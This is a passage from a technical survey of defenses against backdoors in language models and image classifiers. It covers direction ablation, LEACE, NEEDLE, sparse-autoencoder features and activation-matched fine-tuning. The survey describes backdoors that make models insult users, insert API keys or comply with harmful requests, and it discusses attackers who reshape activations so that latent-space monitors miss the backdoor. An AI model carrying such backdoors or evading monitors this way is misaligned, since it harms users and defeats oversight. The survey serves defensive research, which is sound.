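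In the opposite kind of failure, the defender gets a clear estimate but the backdoor survives its removal. Suppose the model handles four kinds of prompt, and the trigger adds 1 to a different entry of the activation for each kind. Clean inputs are at $(0,0,0,0)$, and triggered inputs are at $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,0,1)$. With equal numbers of each,

$$\delta = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), \qquad r = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).$$

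A triggered input of the first kind has a component of 0.5 along $r$. Ablation therefore turns it into

$$(1,0,0,0) - 0.5\,(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25).$$

Whether the backdoor still works depends on how later layers use these numbers. If they add the four entries together, the total falls from 1 to 0, and the backdoor stops working. If they activate the backdoor whenever any entry exceeds 0.5, it still works, because one entry is 0.75. The two models have identical activations at this layer, so the defender can't tell them apart by measuring there and has to run the edited model on triggered inputs.

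With $k$ kinds of prompt, ablation leaves $1 - 1/k$ of each kind's signal on its own axis, or 90% for ten kinds. Repeating the procedure doesn't help. After the first ablation, the four triggered activations average to zero, the same as the clean ones, so a new estimate finds no difference. The backdoor still works in the model with the threshold, however. Estimating a direction separately for each kind of prompt would find all four axes, but the defender has to know or guess how the prompts divide into kinds.

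Ablation can remove a signal spread over many neurons, as long as the signal points in the same direction for every input. If the trigger adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to every input, it changes all four entries along a single direction, and ablating that direction removes the signal completely. A fixed shift over thousands of entries may be harder to estimate if it is too small to notice in any one of them, but once the defender has its direction, ablation removes it regardless of its size. Spreading the signal hinders pruning far more, because a defense that deletes individual neurons has to find and delete all the neurons involved.

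In Adaptive-Patch, Qi and colleagues trained on single patches and attacked with all of them together. If each patch moved activations along its own axis, as in the example above, four patches together would produce $(1,1,1,1)$. Ablation would remove this combined signal entirely, because it lies exactly along $r$, but would leave most of the signal from each patch alone. Real patches may not add up so neatly, but the example shows how varied triggers could hide the training images from a filter without protecting the final attack from ablation.

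A behavior that several mechanisms can trigger independently would be harder to remove by ablating a single direction. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained chat models so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the estimated refusal direction while the models continue to refuse. Something other than that direction must therefore produce the refusals.

### What LEACE guarantees

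Both examples depend on the difference between linear and nonlinear computation. Research on concept erasure, which aims to remove a chosen property from a model's activations, has made this difference precise. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced the central method, least-squares concept erasure.

A linear predictor uses a single weighted sum, $\beta \cdot h + \alpha$, to predict whether the trigger is present. After LEACE, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best predictor that always gives the same output, for any convex loss, including those usually used to train classifiers. This guarantee holds if and only if inputs with and without the trigger have the same average activation.

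EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a post from the research group behind the method, shows that with a convex loss, a linear predictor can do better than a constant only if its weights satisfy $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$. This means its average score must be higher for triggered inputs than for clean ones. The condition is necessary because replacing each score with its group's average never increases the expected loss, and a predictor whose averages are equal or in the wrong order can't beat a constant. When $\delta$ is zero, no $\beta$ satisfies the condition.

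The post also gives a reason to prefer $\delta$ when the defender doesn't know exactly what the model computes. If the model uses an unknown linear predictor that is at least somewhat useful for recognizing the trigger, moving activations along $\delta$ is certain to change the predictor's output in the intended direction. Moving them along any other direction might have no effect or the opposite effect.

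Ordinary ablation also makes the averages equal at the layer where the defender estimates $\delta$, so it provides the same linear guarantee there. LEACE does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

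where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations. LEACE subtracts a multiple of $\delta$, just as ablation does, but it takes the covariance into account when choosing the multiple. If activations vary equally in all directions, the formula becomes ordinary ablation measured from $\mu$ instead of from zero. *MidSteer* (2026) also derives a standard steering formula for erasing concepts as a special case of LEACE.

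The guarantee has limits even for linear readers. In the four-axis example, the averages are equal after ablation, but the rule "first entry above 0.5" still catches a quarter of the triggered inputs with no false alarms. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns expected loss and not the share of correct answers. The argument about the last layer has the same limit. If ablation makes triggered and clean trucks score the same on average, nine out of ten triggered trucks could still score 1 point higher for deer than for truck, as long as the tenth scored 19 points higher for truck. Truck would then lead by 1 point on average, but the attack success rate (ASR) would be 90%.

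A linear classifier that chooses among several classes can reveal more than any single linear score. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier with two classes can't reveal an erased concept through its predictions, while one with more classes may reveal it completely. In the example of trucks, ships and deer, triggered and clean inputs both average zero, so no linear predictor of the trigger does better than a constant. Yet the model answers "deer" for every triggered input and for no clean truck or ship.

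Linear erasure does not restrict nonlinear readers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes can still recover an attribute after LEACE and two other linear methods. In a language model, the relevant reader is the rest of the network, whose MLPs are all nonlinear. A neuron with a threshold can turn what remains of a four-axis signal into a number that is high for triggered inputs and low for clean ones. This creates a new difference in means at the next layer, possibly in a direction that the defender never deleted. Measuring $\delta$ again at later layers of the edited model would reveal this.

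The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the edit. He et al. show that, on new data, once the activations are rescaled to vary equally in every direction, the squared length of the remaining difference grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each activation and $n$ is the number of examples. A defender with a few hundred prompts and activations several thousand entries long should therefore expect some linear signal to remain.

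Ablation can't add information about the trigger to the activations at the layer it edits, because it applies the same fixed formula to every input. An edit that uses each input's label can add such information. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* describes an edit that shifts triggered and clean activations by different amounts to make their averages equal. This removes all linear information about the concept, but networks trained on the edited data often recognized the concept better than networks trained on the original data, because the edit had added information about the label.

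Erasing nonlinear information as well is possible, but it also removes useful information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, built a method that does this gradually and measured how much useful information is lost as erasure proceeds. The loss was smaller for more capable models whose activations keep different properties better separated. A backdoor defender often doesn't need full erasure, because a model that still encodes the trigger is harmless if its later layers don't act on it.

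## How well does removing a direction work on ordinary backdoors?

Deleting directions removed most of the backdoors in the two main tests, which covered 15 language models and 33 image classifiers. The researchers knew the trigger each time, and none of the attackers had prepared for ablation.

Kim and colleagues ran the language-model test with their method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights to remove one direction per layer while protecting the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. They trained six backdoored copies each of Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, one for each combination of three behaviors and two triggers. The behaviors were replying "You are stupid!", refusing harmless requests with a fixed apology (targeted refusal), and inserting the made-up API key into code. The triggers were the invented word "BadMagic" and a line giving the current year.

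### How NEEDLE edits a layer

The defender gives the model 100 ordinary prompts and the same prompts with the trigger, and records its activations while it responds. At each layer, they average the activations over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each set, and take the difference between the two means. They also remove the part of this difference along the average ordinary activation, much as Dang and Ngo removed the common component.

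How well ablation works depends heavily on which tokens the direction is taken from. When Kim and colleagues used plain ablation on an insult backdoor in Gemma, a direction averaged over whole responses reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5.5%. A direction taken from the last token of the prompt left the ASR at 100%, and one from the first token of the response reduced it only to 78.5%. Ablation can therefore fail because the defender used the wrong tokens, even when a direction that would work exists.

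Averaging over responses also means the direction partly represents what the model is writing. Kim and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to estimate which words each direction makes more likely. For the insult backdoor, the top words included "stupid" and "idiots". For the code backdoor, they included "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with "Bad" and "MAGIC" from the trigger. A random direction gave unrelated words.

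To find the refusal directions, the defender compares 100 responses that refuse a harmful request with 100 that comply. The difference in means gives the first direction. Three more describe how individual pairs vary around that average, so NEEDLE protects a four-dimensional subspace. On a set of harmful prompts, deleting all four directions at one layer reduced refusals from 95% to 18% in Gemma and from 96% to 44% in Qwen. Random deletions of the same size left refusal rates between 56% and 81%. The subspace therefore captures much but not all of what produces refusals, and less in Qwen than in Gemma.

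Let $b$ be a layer's backdoor direction and let the columns of $R$ be its four refusal directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. NEEDLE first removes the part of $b$ that lies in the refusal subspace, then uses the remainder $u$ to edit the layer's output matrices:

$$u = b - RR^{\top}b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

The edited layer adds nothing along $b$, because $b \cdot u = \|u\|^2$. Its contribution along every refusal direction is unchanged, because $u$ is orthogonal to all of them.

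Suppose there is one refusal direction, $(1, 0)$, the backdoor direction is $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the layer would have added $(5, 0)$. Ordinary ablation changes this to $(3.2, -2.4)$, which lowers the refusal component from 5 to 3.2. NEEDLE changes it to $(5, -3.75)$, which keeps the refusal component at 5. Both edits remove the component along $b$, but NEEDLE's change is larger, 3.75 units long instead of 3. The closer $b$ is to the refusal subspace, the larger NEEDLE's change becomes, and if $b$ lies inside that subspace, no edit can remove the backdoor component while preserving the refusal component.

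NEEDLE edits the middle and later layers in order. Each edit changes the inputs to later layers, so the refusal components can still drift. After each edit, the defender measures this drift and fits a correction to the layer's MLP output matrix that adds nothing along $b$.

Since every layer has its own backdoor direction, the edit gives a weaker guarantee than orthogonalizing the whole model against one direction. A layer can no longer write along its own $b$, but anything earlier layers wrote along that direction stays in the residual stream. The evidence that NEEDLE works therefore has to come from the edited model's behavior.

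### Results on six backdoors

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four defenses that retrain the model. Clean fine-tuning trains on ordinary prompts and answers. Trigger fine-tuning adds the trigger to those prompts but keeps the ordinary answers, and is the only one of the four that requires knowing the trigger. CROW trains the model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to find suspicious components, then suppresses those components and retrains.

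The table gives averages over the six backdoors. Capability loss is the relative drop in benchmark scores, so a negative number means scores improved. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in how often the model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request.

| Defense | ASR, Gemma (%) | ASR, Qwen (%) | Capability loss, Gemma (%) | Capability loss, Qwen (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma | Harmful answers, Qwen |
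|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 | 99.08 | – | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 5.00 | 0.48 | 0.72 | +3.95 | −3.74 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25 | 65.42 | −0.77 | −2.00 | +1.44 | −2.43 |
| Trigger fine-tuning | 29.42 | 29.58 | −0.70 | −1.90 | +5.96 | +3.44 |
| CROW | 5.00 | 63.25 | 14.80 | 4.49 | +19.78 | +3.55 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 | 27.75 | −1.64 | −3.89 | +6.49 | +1.35 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models and changed ordinary answers least. On prompts without the trigger, the KL divergence, which measures the change in next-token probabilities, was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen for NEEDLE, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the retraining methods. Some of the change from retraining was beneficial, since three of the four methods raised benchmark scores.

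The apparent safety improvement on Qwen comes from a single backdoor, in one of the insult models. That model had been giving harmful answers to 57% of harmful requests, and NEEDLE halved that rate. Across the other five backdoors, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

NEEDLE's lead over trigger fine-tuning comes entirely from the code backdoors. On the other four, trigger fine-tuning left an average ASR of 0.25% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE. On the code backdoors, trigger fine-tuning left an ASR of 84% to 91.5%, while NEEDLE left 0% in every case. But the code comparison was uneven. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, while trigger fine-tuning used general instructions, which gave the model little chance to unlearn backdoors that work only on coding requests.

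A backdoor can also still work despite a low ASR if its output is worded differently. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong about reproducing ablation and steering defenses, describes a technique that looked 95% effective but was only 46% effective, because the usual score counted a slightly reworded refusal as a cure. Kim and colleagues scored refusals more broadly, by looking for any of several phrases such as "sorry". But for code they counted only the exact API key, so a model that inserted a different key would have scored 0%.

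NEEDLE also worked on three other models with insult backdoors. It reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.5% on the larger Gemma-3-12B. The main tests used fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, so Kim and colleagues also planted backdoors by training all the weights of the two smaller models. NEEDLE reduced the ASR on these models to 5% and 2%. A backdoor can therefore remain concentrated along a few directions even when the attacker trains every weight.

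### When the backdoor is itself a refusal

NEEDLE was least effective against targeted refusal. It left attack success rates of 0% and 6.5% for the two triggers on Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. The method has to remove one kind of refusal while preserving another, and the two share many directions.

Kim and colleagues measured this overlap as the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal directions, averaged over the edited layers. A value of 1 means the backdoor direction lies entirely within the refusal subspace. In a space of a few thousand dimensions, a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.04 with four refusal directions.

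| Backdoor | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Targeted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

At a similarity of 0.86, about three quarters of the direction's squared length lies inside the subspace that NEEDLE protects. By the formula above, removing it while preserving refusal requires a change about twice as long as the one ordinary ablation makes.

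The usual way of estimating the direction also works badly for this backdoor. The triggered responses are refusals and the ordinary ones are not, so the difference in means would mostly separate refusing from answering. Kim and colleagues therefore had the model read the same ordinary answer after the prompt with and without the trigger, so that only the trigger differed between the two groups. The resulting signal was very weak. By their measure, the signal of the insult backdoor in Gemma was a hundred to ten thousand times stronger.

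Trigger fine-tuning removed targeted refusal more completely than NEEDLE, leaving an ASR of 0.5% in all four models. Both methods also made the models less safe by weakening their refusal of harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to 1% to 7% of these requests before any defense, 3% to 16% after NEEDLE, and 19% to 23% after trigger fine-tuning.

### The safety cost of plain ablation

Overlap with refusal also matters when the backdoor doesn't involve refusing. Kim and colleagues tested this on Gemma with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger by removing parts of NEEDLE to see what each contributed.

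| Version | ASR (%) | Increase in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 5.5 | 14.01 |
| Protects one refusal direction | 2.0 | 11.62 |
| Protects four, without correction | 2.0 | 6.70 |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0 | 5.83 |

Plain ablation removed the backdoor nearly as well as the full method, NEEDLE, but it led to more harmful answers. On the 749 harmful requests in the test, it added about 105 harmful answers, compared with about 44 for NEEDLE. The pattern was the same on Qwen, with increases of 12.77 points for plain ablation and 3.96 for NEEDLE. Most of NEEDLE's benefit came from protecting four directions instead of one. Its final correction prevented only about seven harmful answers, which could be chance.

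This Gemma model already answered 47.5% of the harmful requests before any defense. The three additional models had seen examples of safe refusals during their backdoor training, and NEEDLE raised their rates of harmful answers by at most 2.5 points. How much ablation increases harmful answers may therefore depend on how robust refusal was to begin with.

Similar side effects appear outside backdoor research. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Steering toward other behaviors made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) more successful but barely changed scores on two tests of general knowledge. Checking an edited model only on capability benchmarks could miss this kind of damage.

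### One direction in a vision transformer

Karayalçin and colleagues ran a stricter test, deleting one direction from an entire vision transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. They used matched images to compute the difference in means at each layer. They then tested how well adding or subtracting each layer's direction controlled the backdoor, and chose the layer with the largest improvement over the previous one. Finally, they orthogonalized the model's weights against that layer's direction.

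The table covers the 33 public models whose backdoors originally worked at least 90% of the time. The last column shows how often the edited model gave a triggered image its true class.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Triggered images correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
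| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

Removing the direction cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training images poisoned, that attack's ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The edited models still misclassified many triggered images, partly because the trigger distorts the picture.

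Blended may have resisted removal because its trigger covers the whole image. Karayalçin and colleagues observe that each patch contains a different part of the trigger, so the early layers have to detect different features in different places. This resembles the earlier trigger that used a different axis for each kind of prompt. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the same attack was easy to remove on CIFAR-10.

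Removing a direction can also damage the target class with little effect on overall accuracy. The appendix lists recall, the share of a class's images that the model recognizes, before and after the edit for a single class, evidently the target class. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, recall fell from 89% to 74% for an attack called SSBA, from 73% to 38% for BPP, and from 90% to zero for TrojanNN. These drops barely affect overall accuracy because the class makes up only 1% of the test images. They probably occur because the backdoor and the legitimate class share a direction, the conflict described in the previous section. The damage was milder for TrojanNN and SSBA on Tiny ImageNet with 10% poison, where recall stayed near 90%.

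The study covered seven standard attacks, which did not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch. Several of the seven use triggers that are hard to see or that vary from image to image, but Karayalçin and colleagues don't describe any of them as designed to make triggered and clean activations inseparable.

### Features shared by different backdoors

A defender who doesn't know the trigger might still succeed if different backdoors use the same directions. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into a few features out of many thousands, each with its own direction.

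Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to a clean copy of Qwen3-8B and to backdoored copies, and recorded which features changed most. Five features ranked among the top ten for at least two of three source backdoors. They then used steering, rather than ablation, to test whether these features affected behavior, subtracting a feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts or adding it on clean ones.

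The table shows how much the attack success rate (ASR) fell when either of two features was suppressed. It also includes a difference-in-means direction computed from one backdoor and applied to the others.

| Backdoor | Feature F25828 (%) | Feature F33881 (%) | Difference in means (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 89 | 98 | 79.8 |
| Printing a fixed threatening message | 97 | 8 | 62.0 |
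| Refusing harmless requests | 100 | 44 | 77.0 |
| Unsafe advice when a country is named | 81 | 79 | 39.4 |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 0 | 96 | 0.0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, edited weights | 5 | 42 | 1.9 |

Only the first two of the six backdoors were used to help select the features. For each fine-tuned backdoor, at least one feature suppressed it by 81% or more, which is good evidence that the backdoors share some of their mechanism. But no feature worked on all of them, and a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't test which one to use. These figures also don't show whether the steered model's answers were otherwise normal.

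Adding features to clean prompts gave weaker evidence. One feature produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts. But Mahmoud and colleagues computed a direction from general questions such as "Are you a malicious model?", and adding it produced the wrong label on 100%, even though suppressing it hardly affected the sentiment backdoors. A direction can therefore cause a behavior without being the one the backdoor uses, so the suppression tests matter more for removal.

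Two other cases did not fit this pattern. In password-locking, the model refuses to help until the user gives a password, so the trigger restores normal behavior. Suppressing the shared features did nothing in this case. In an inductive backdoor, the model had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and applied this to unrelated questions. The shared features had little effect, and the two features that controlled the behavior were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics.

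### Attackers who expect the removal

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did test its method against attackers who knew about it. The method deletes directions in the fine-tuning weight change that a brief round of clean fine-tuning doesn't reproduce. It needs the original weights but not the trigger. On two models that answer questions about images or caption them, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of six standard attacks to 0%. The choice of directions mattered, because deleting the same number at random in one of these models left average ASRs between 37% and 71%.

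When an attacker trained the backdoor to resemble clean fine-tuning, the method still removed it in every case where the backdoor worked. But the defender had made the selection rule stricter in response to this attack, and the attacker did not get to adapt to the new rule.

Kim and colleagues list the lack of a test against adaptive attackers among NEEDLE's limitations. All their backdoors came from poisoned data that linked an explicit trigger to a particular behavior. Their simulated attackers had no reason to weaken the signal along the estimated direction, or to merge it with behavior the defender wants to keep.

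## Can a backdoor in a language model look normal from the inside?

A backdoor can pass some tests of a model's internals even when nobody designed it to. The clearest examples come from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless triggers planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Three Latin words make a Gaperon model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German.

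### A trigger that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They used activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. In the first, the prompt contains the trigger, and the researchers save the activations. In the second, they replace the trigger with noise, so the model continues in English. The third repeats the second, except that they copy in one activation from the first. If the output moves back toward French, that activation carries some of the trigger's signal. Let $L$ be the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. Then

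$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{noise}}}{L_{\text{triggered}} - L_{\text{noise}}},$$

which is 0 if the copied activation changes nothing and 1 if it restores the full effect.

The signal forms in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, combine the trigger's nine tokens into the last token's vector. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20% to 25%. Scrambling the nine tokens nearly always disables the trigger, but reordering its three words usually doesn't. Five of the six possible word orders work at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal works 70% of the time.

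After layer 7, the signal stays in the last token's vector. Replacing that vector at a single layer (5, 15 or 31) with one from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the effect. The last layer's MLP then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

To test whether the signal looked like French as it passed through the model, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on 30 sentences in both languages. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English in layers 17 to 26 and as French only near the end. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal is orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, so a defense based on detecting French would miss it.

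The probe result is clearer than this geometric explanation. Kulumba and colleagues also subtracted the activations of each English sentence from those of its French translation, and the differences had a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, the model had no stable French direction for the signal to be at right angles to. A simpler explanation may be that the probes correctly label the language of the text so far, which is mostly English in a triggered prompt even though the model is about to continue in French. In the probes' training sentences, the text so far and the next word are always in the same language, so training didn't require the probes to distinguish the two.

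Under either explanation, the signal is hidden only from this kind of probe. The last token's vector must still differ between runs with and without the trigger, because copying it from one run to the other has an effect.

### How the trigger can also use ordinary language heads

An earlier study of the same models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, seems to point the other way. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) argued that the triggers take over components the model already uses to choose its output language. They used patching to rank the attention heads twice. One ranking compared the real trigger with fake Latin phrases, and the other compared French or German text with English text, neither of which contained a trigger.

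They then measured the overlap between the two top-ten lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. Two lists that share five heads contain 15 distinct heads, so their index is 5/15, or 0.33. Across three model sizes and both languages, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The index expected by chance is less than 0.01.

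Both findings can be true because they mostly concern different layers. The heads that detect the trigger are in layers 3 to 7. The heads in Gaperon-8B that respond most strongly to both the French trigger and French text are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes predicted "English". The signal can therefore pass through the middle layers in an unfamiliar form and then reach the components that normally process French near the output.

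When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. But French hardly changed in the 8B and 24B models, so the overlap doesn't prove that the French trigger depends on those heads. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have several ways of producing it. The German result is a warning for defenders because removing the components that carry out the backdoor also damages a legitimate ability.

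### Detecting the trigger and controlling it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, searched the same models for smaller parts that a defender could remove. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few features. To avoid selecting features that only represent French, they compared triggered prompts with both ordinary translation requests and random training text.

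At layer 15 of the 8B model, some individual features separated triggered prompts from the others perfectly or almost perfectly, but many of these had no influence on the behavior. One feature in the attention output detected the trigger without error, yet adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Removing the features selected in that run didn't weaken the backdoor at all.

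Features in the residual stream gave much more control. Removing a selected set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. A similar edit for the German trigger cut the rate from 92% to zero. Adding a single feature at layer 22, where the language probes detected only English, made the model continue 54% of clean English prompts in French. The hidden signal therefore has at least one direction that a defender can use, but finding it requires comparison with the trigger rather than with French.

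That is a problem for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Antoun and colleagues approximated this case by training autoencoders on text with the trigger removed. At layer 15, passing the activations through these autoencoders by itself disrupted the backdoor, so they couldn't test what removing features would add. At layer 26, removing features lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. But they used triggered prompts to choose which features to remove, which such an auditor could not do.

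### Harmful requests that come to resemble harmless ones

Switching languages is a harmless stand-in for behaviors that worry defenders more, such as complying with harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines backdoors that make Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with such requests. It compares the model's activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger.

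At layer 1, harmful requests with and without the trigger looked almost the same. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved away from the other harmful ones and toward the harmless ones. At layer 31, they had a higher average cosine similarity to harmless requests than to harmful requests without the trigger. A monitor that looks for harmful requests in the late layers could therefore miss the ones that activate the backdoor.

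The model was not trained to hide the trigger this way. The trigger is probably hidden because late activations largely reflect what the model is about to write, and the model answers both harmless and triggered requests but refuses the rest.

As with image classifiers, a defender who compares the same requests with and without the trigger should still find a large difference in means. But much of that difference may be between answering and refusing, so deleting its direction could make the model worse at refusing. NEEDLE protects the refusal directions, but Kim and colleagues did not test it on backdoors that suppress refusal, and those backdoors may work mainly through the same directions.

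The resemblance isn't complete, because a few neurons can have unusual activations without much effect on the cosine similarity of the whole vector. Li and colleagues looked for neurons whose average activation on triggered requests was far from their average on the other two groups. Weakening these neurons, about 0.1% of the total, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 95% of its original value in tests on six models.

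### A refusal direction that looks unchanged

An auditor who knows which behavior to worry about, but not the trigger, might check whether the direction corresponding to that behavior has changed. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models for this situation. The defender has the model's weights but no training data or clean copy for comparison.

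In a LessWrong post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues measured the length of the refusal direction at every layer in six language models. For each model, they compared a clean version with four backdoored ones, two trained to stop refusing when the trigger appears and two to write in a negative tone. The lengths were nearly the same. In the middle layers of three models, the direction was slightly shorter in the backdoored versions, but they conclude that the gap "seems unusable as a detector."

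This is unsurprising, because a defender without the trigger has to estimate the refusal direction from ordinary prompts, where the backdoor is inactive. The test also measures only the vector's length, which can stay the same when the vector turns. It is therefore limited evidence for the post's broader claim that a backdoor that suppresses refusal seems unrelated to the model's own direction for not refusing.

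The most successful internal test in the benchmark does use the refusal direction, but it measures how the model computes the component along it. Let $B(\theta, x) = h \cdot \hat{d}$ be that component for input $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$. The test takes the mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x},$$

which describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of each weight on $B$. The largest singular value of $M$, written $\sigma_1$, measures how strong this effect can be. It is large when the model is refusing a request through its usual refusal mechanism. If a trigger bypasses that mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should fall. The defender adds a candidate trigger $c$ to the prompt and computes the ratio

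$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}.$$

A low ratio is a warning sign if the candidate trigger also produces the harmful behavior. According to the post, combining this ratio with the refusal component identified the planted trigger 42% of the time. Two methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients never found it, and instead found strings that work as general jailbreaks. The comparison gives the ratio an advantage, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates in the benchmark's look-up tests. Still, the way the model uses a direction can change while the direction's length stays normal.

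Many of these models also produced odd outputs. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, half of the candidate strings that were not the trigger elicited harmful answers at least 53% of the time. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points from those of a clean fine-tuned copy. The defender in this scenario has no such copy, so the shift would be hard to notice.

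### Hiding the backdoor on purpose

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker who controls training can reshape a language model's activations so that many monitors miss the backdoor while it still works. But on a harder task, writing correct database queries, they found that the model made more mistakes when its activations were disguised.

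Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors often became weaker or failed to form when training also required activations to stay close to a clean model's. This is compatible with the result of Bailey and colleagues, because a model can evade a monitor without its activations matching a clean model's.

### Comparing the model with an imitation of itself

Activation-matched fine-tuning is a detection method that takes advantage of this stricter requirement. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed it for an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behavior. The auditor starts with a public model that they believe to be clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. The training minimizes

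$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\|h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$, and $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is that of the reference model in training. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the backdoor.

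The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and scores each prompt by how much their activations disagree:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

A high score on a prompt shows that the suspect model is doing something the reference model never learned. Prompts related to the trigger often score high too, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger.

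One test model has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, written by a language model given no information about any backdoor. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above. The topics of these two groups together nearly describe the trigger, although neither group activates the backdoor.

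The table covers all eight backdoored models in the study. The first number column shows how many standard deviations triggered prompts scored above harmless prompts, and the second shows the same for similar prompts that should not activate the backdoor. The last two columns measure how close the groups related to the backdoor came to the top of the list of 518. A perfect ranking scores 1.

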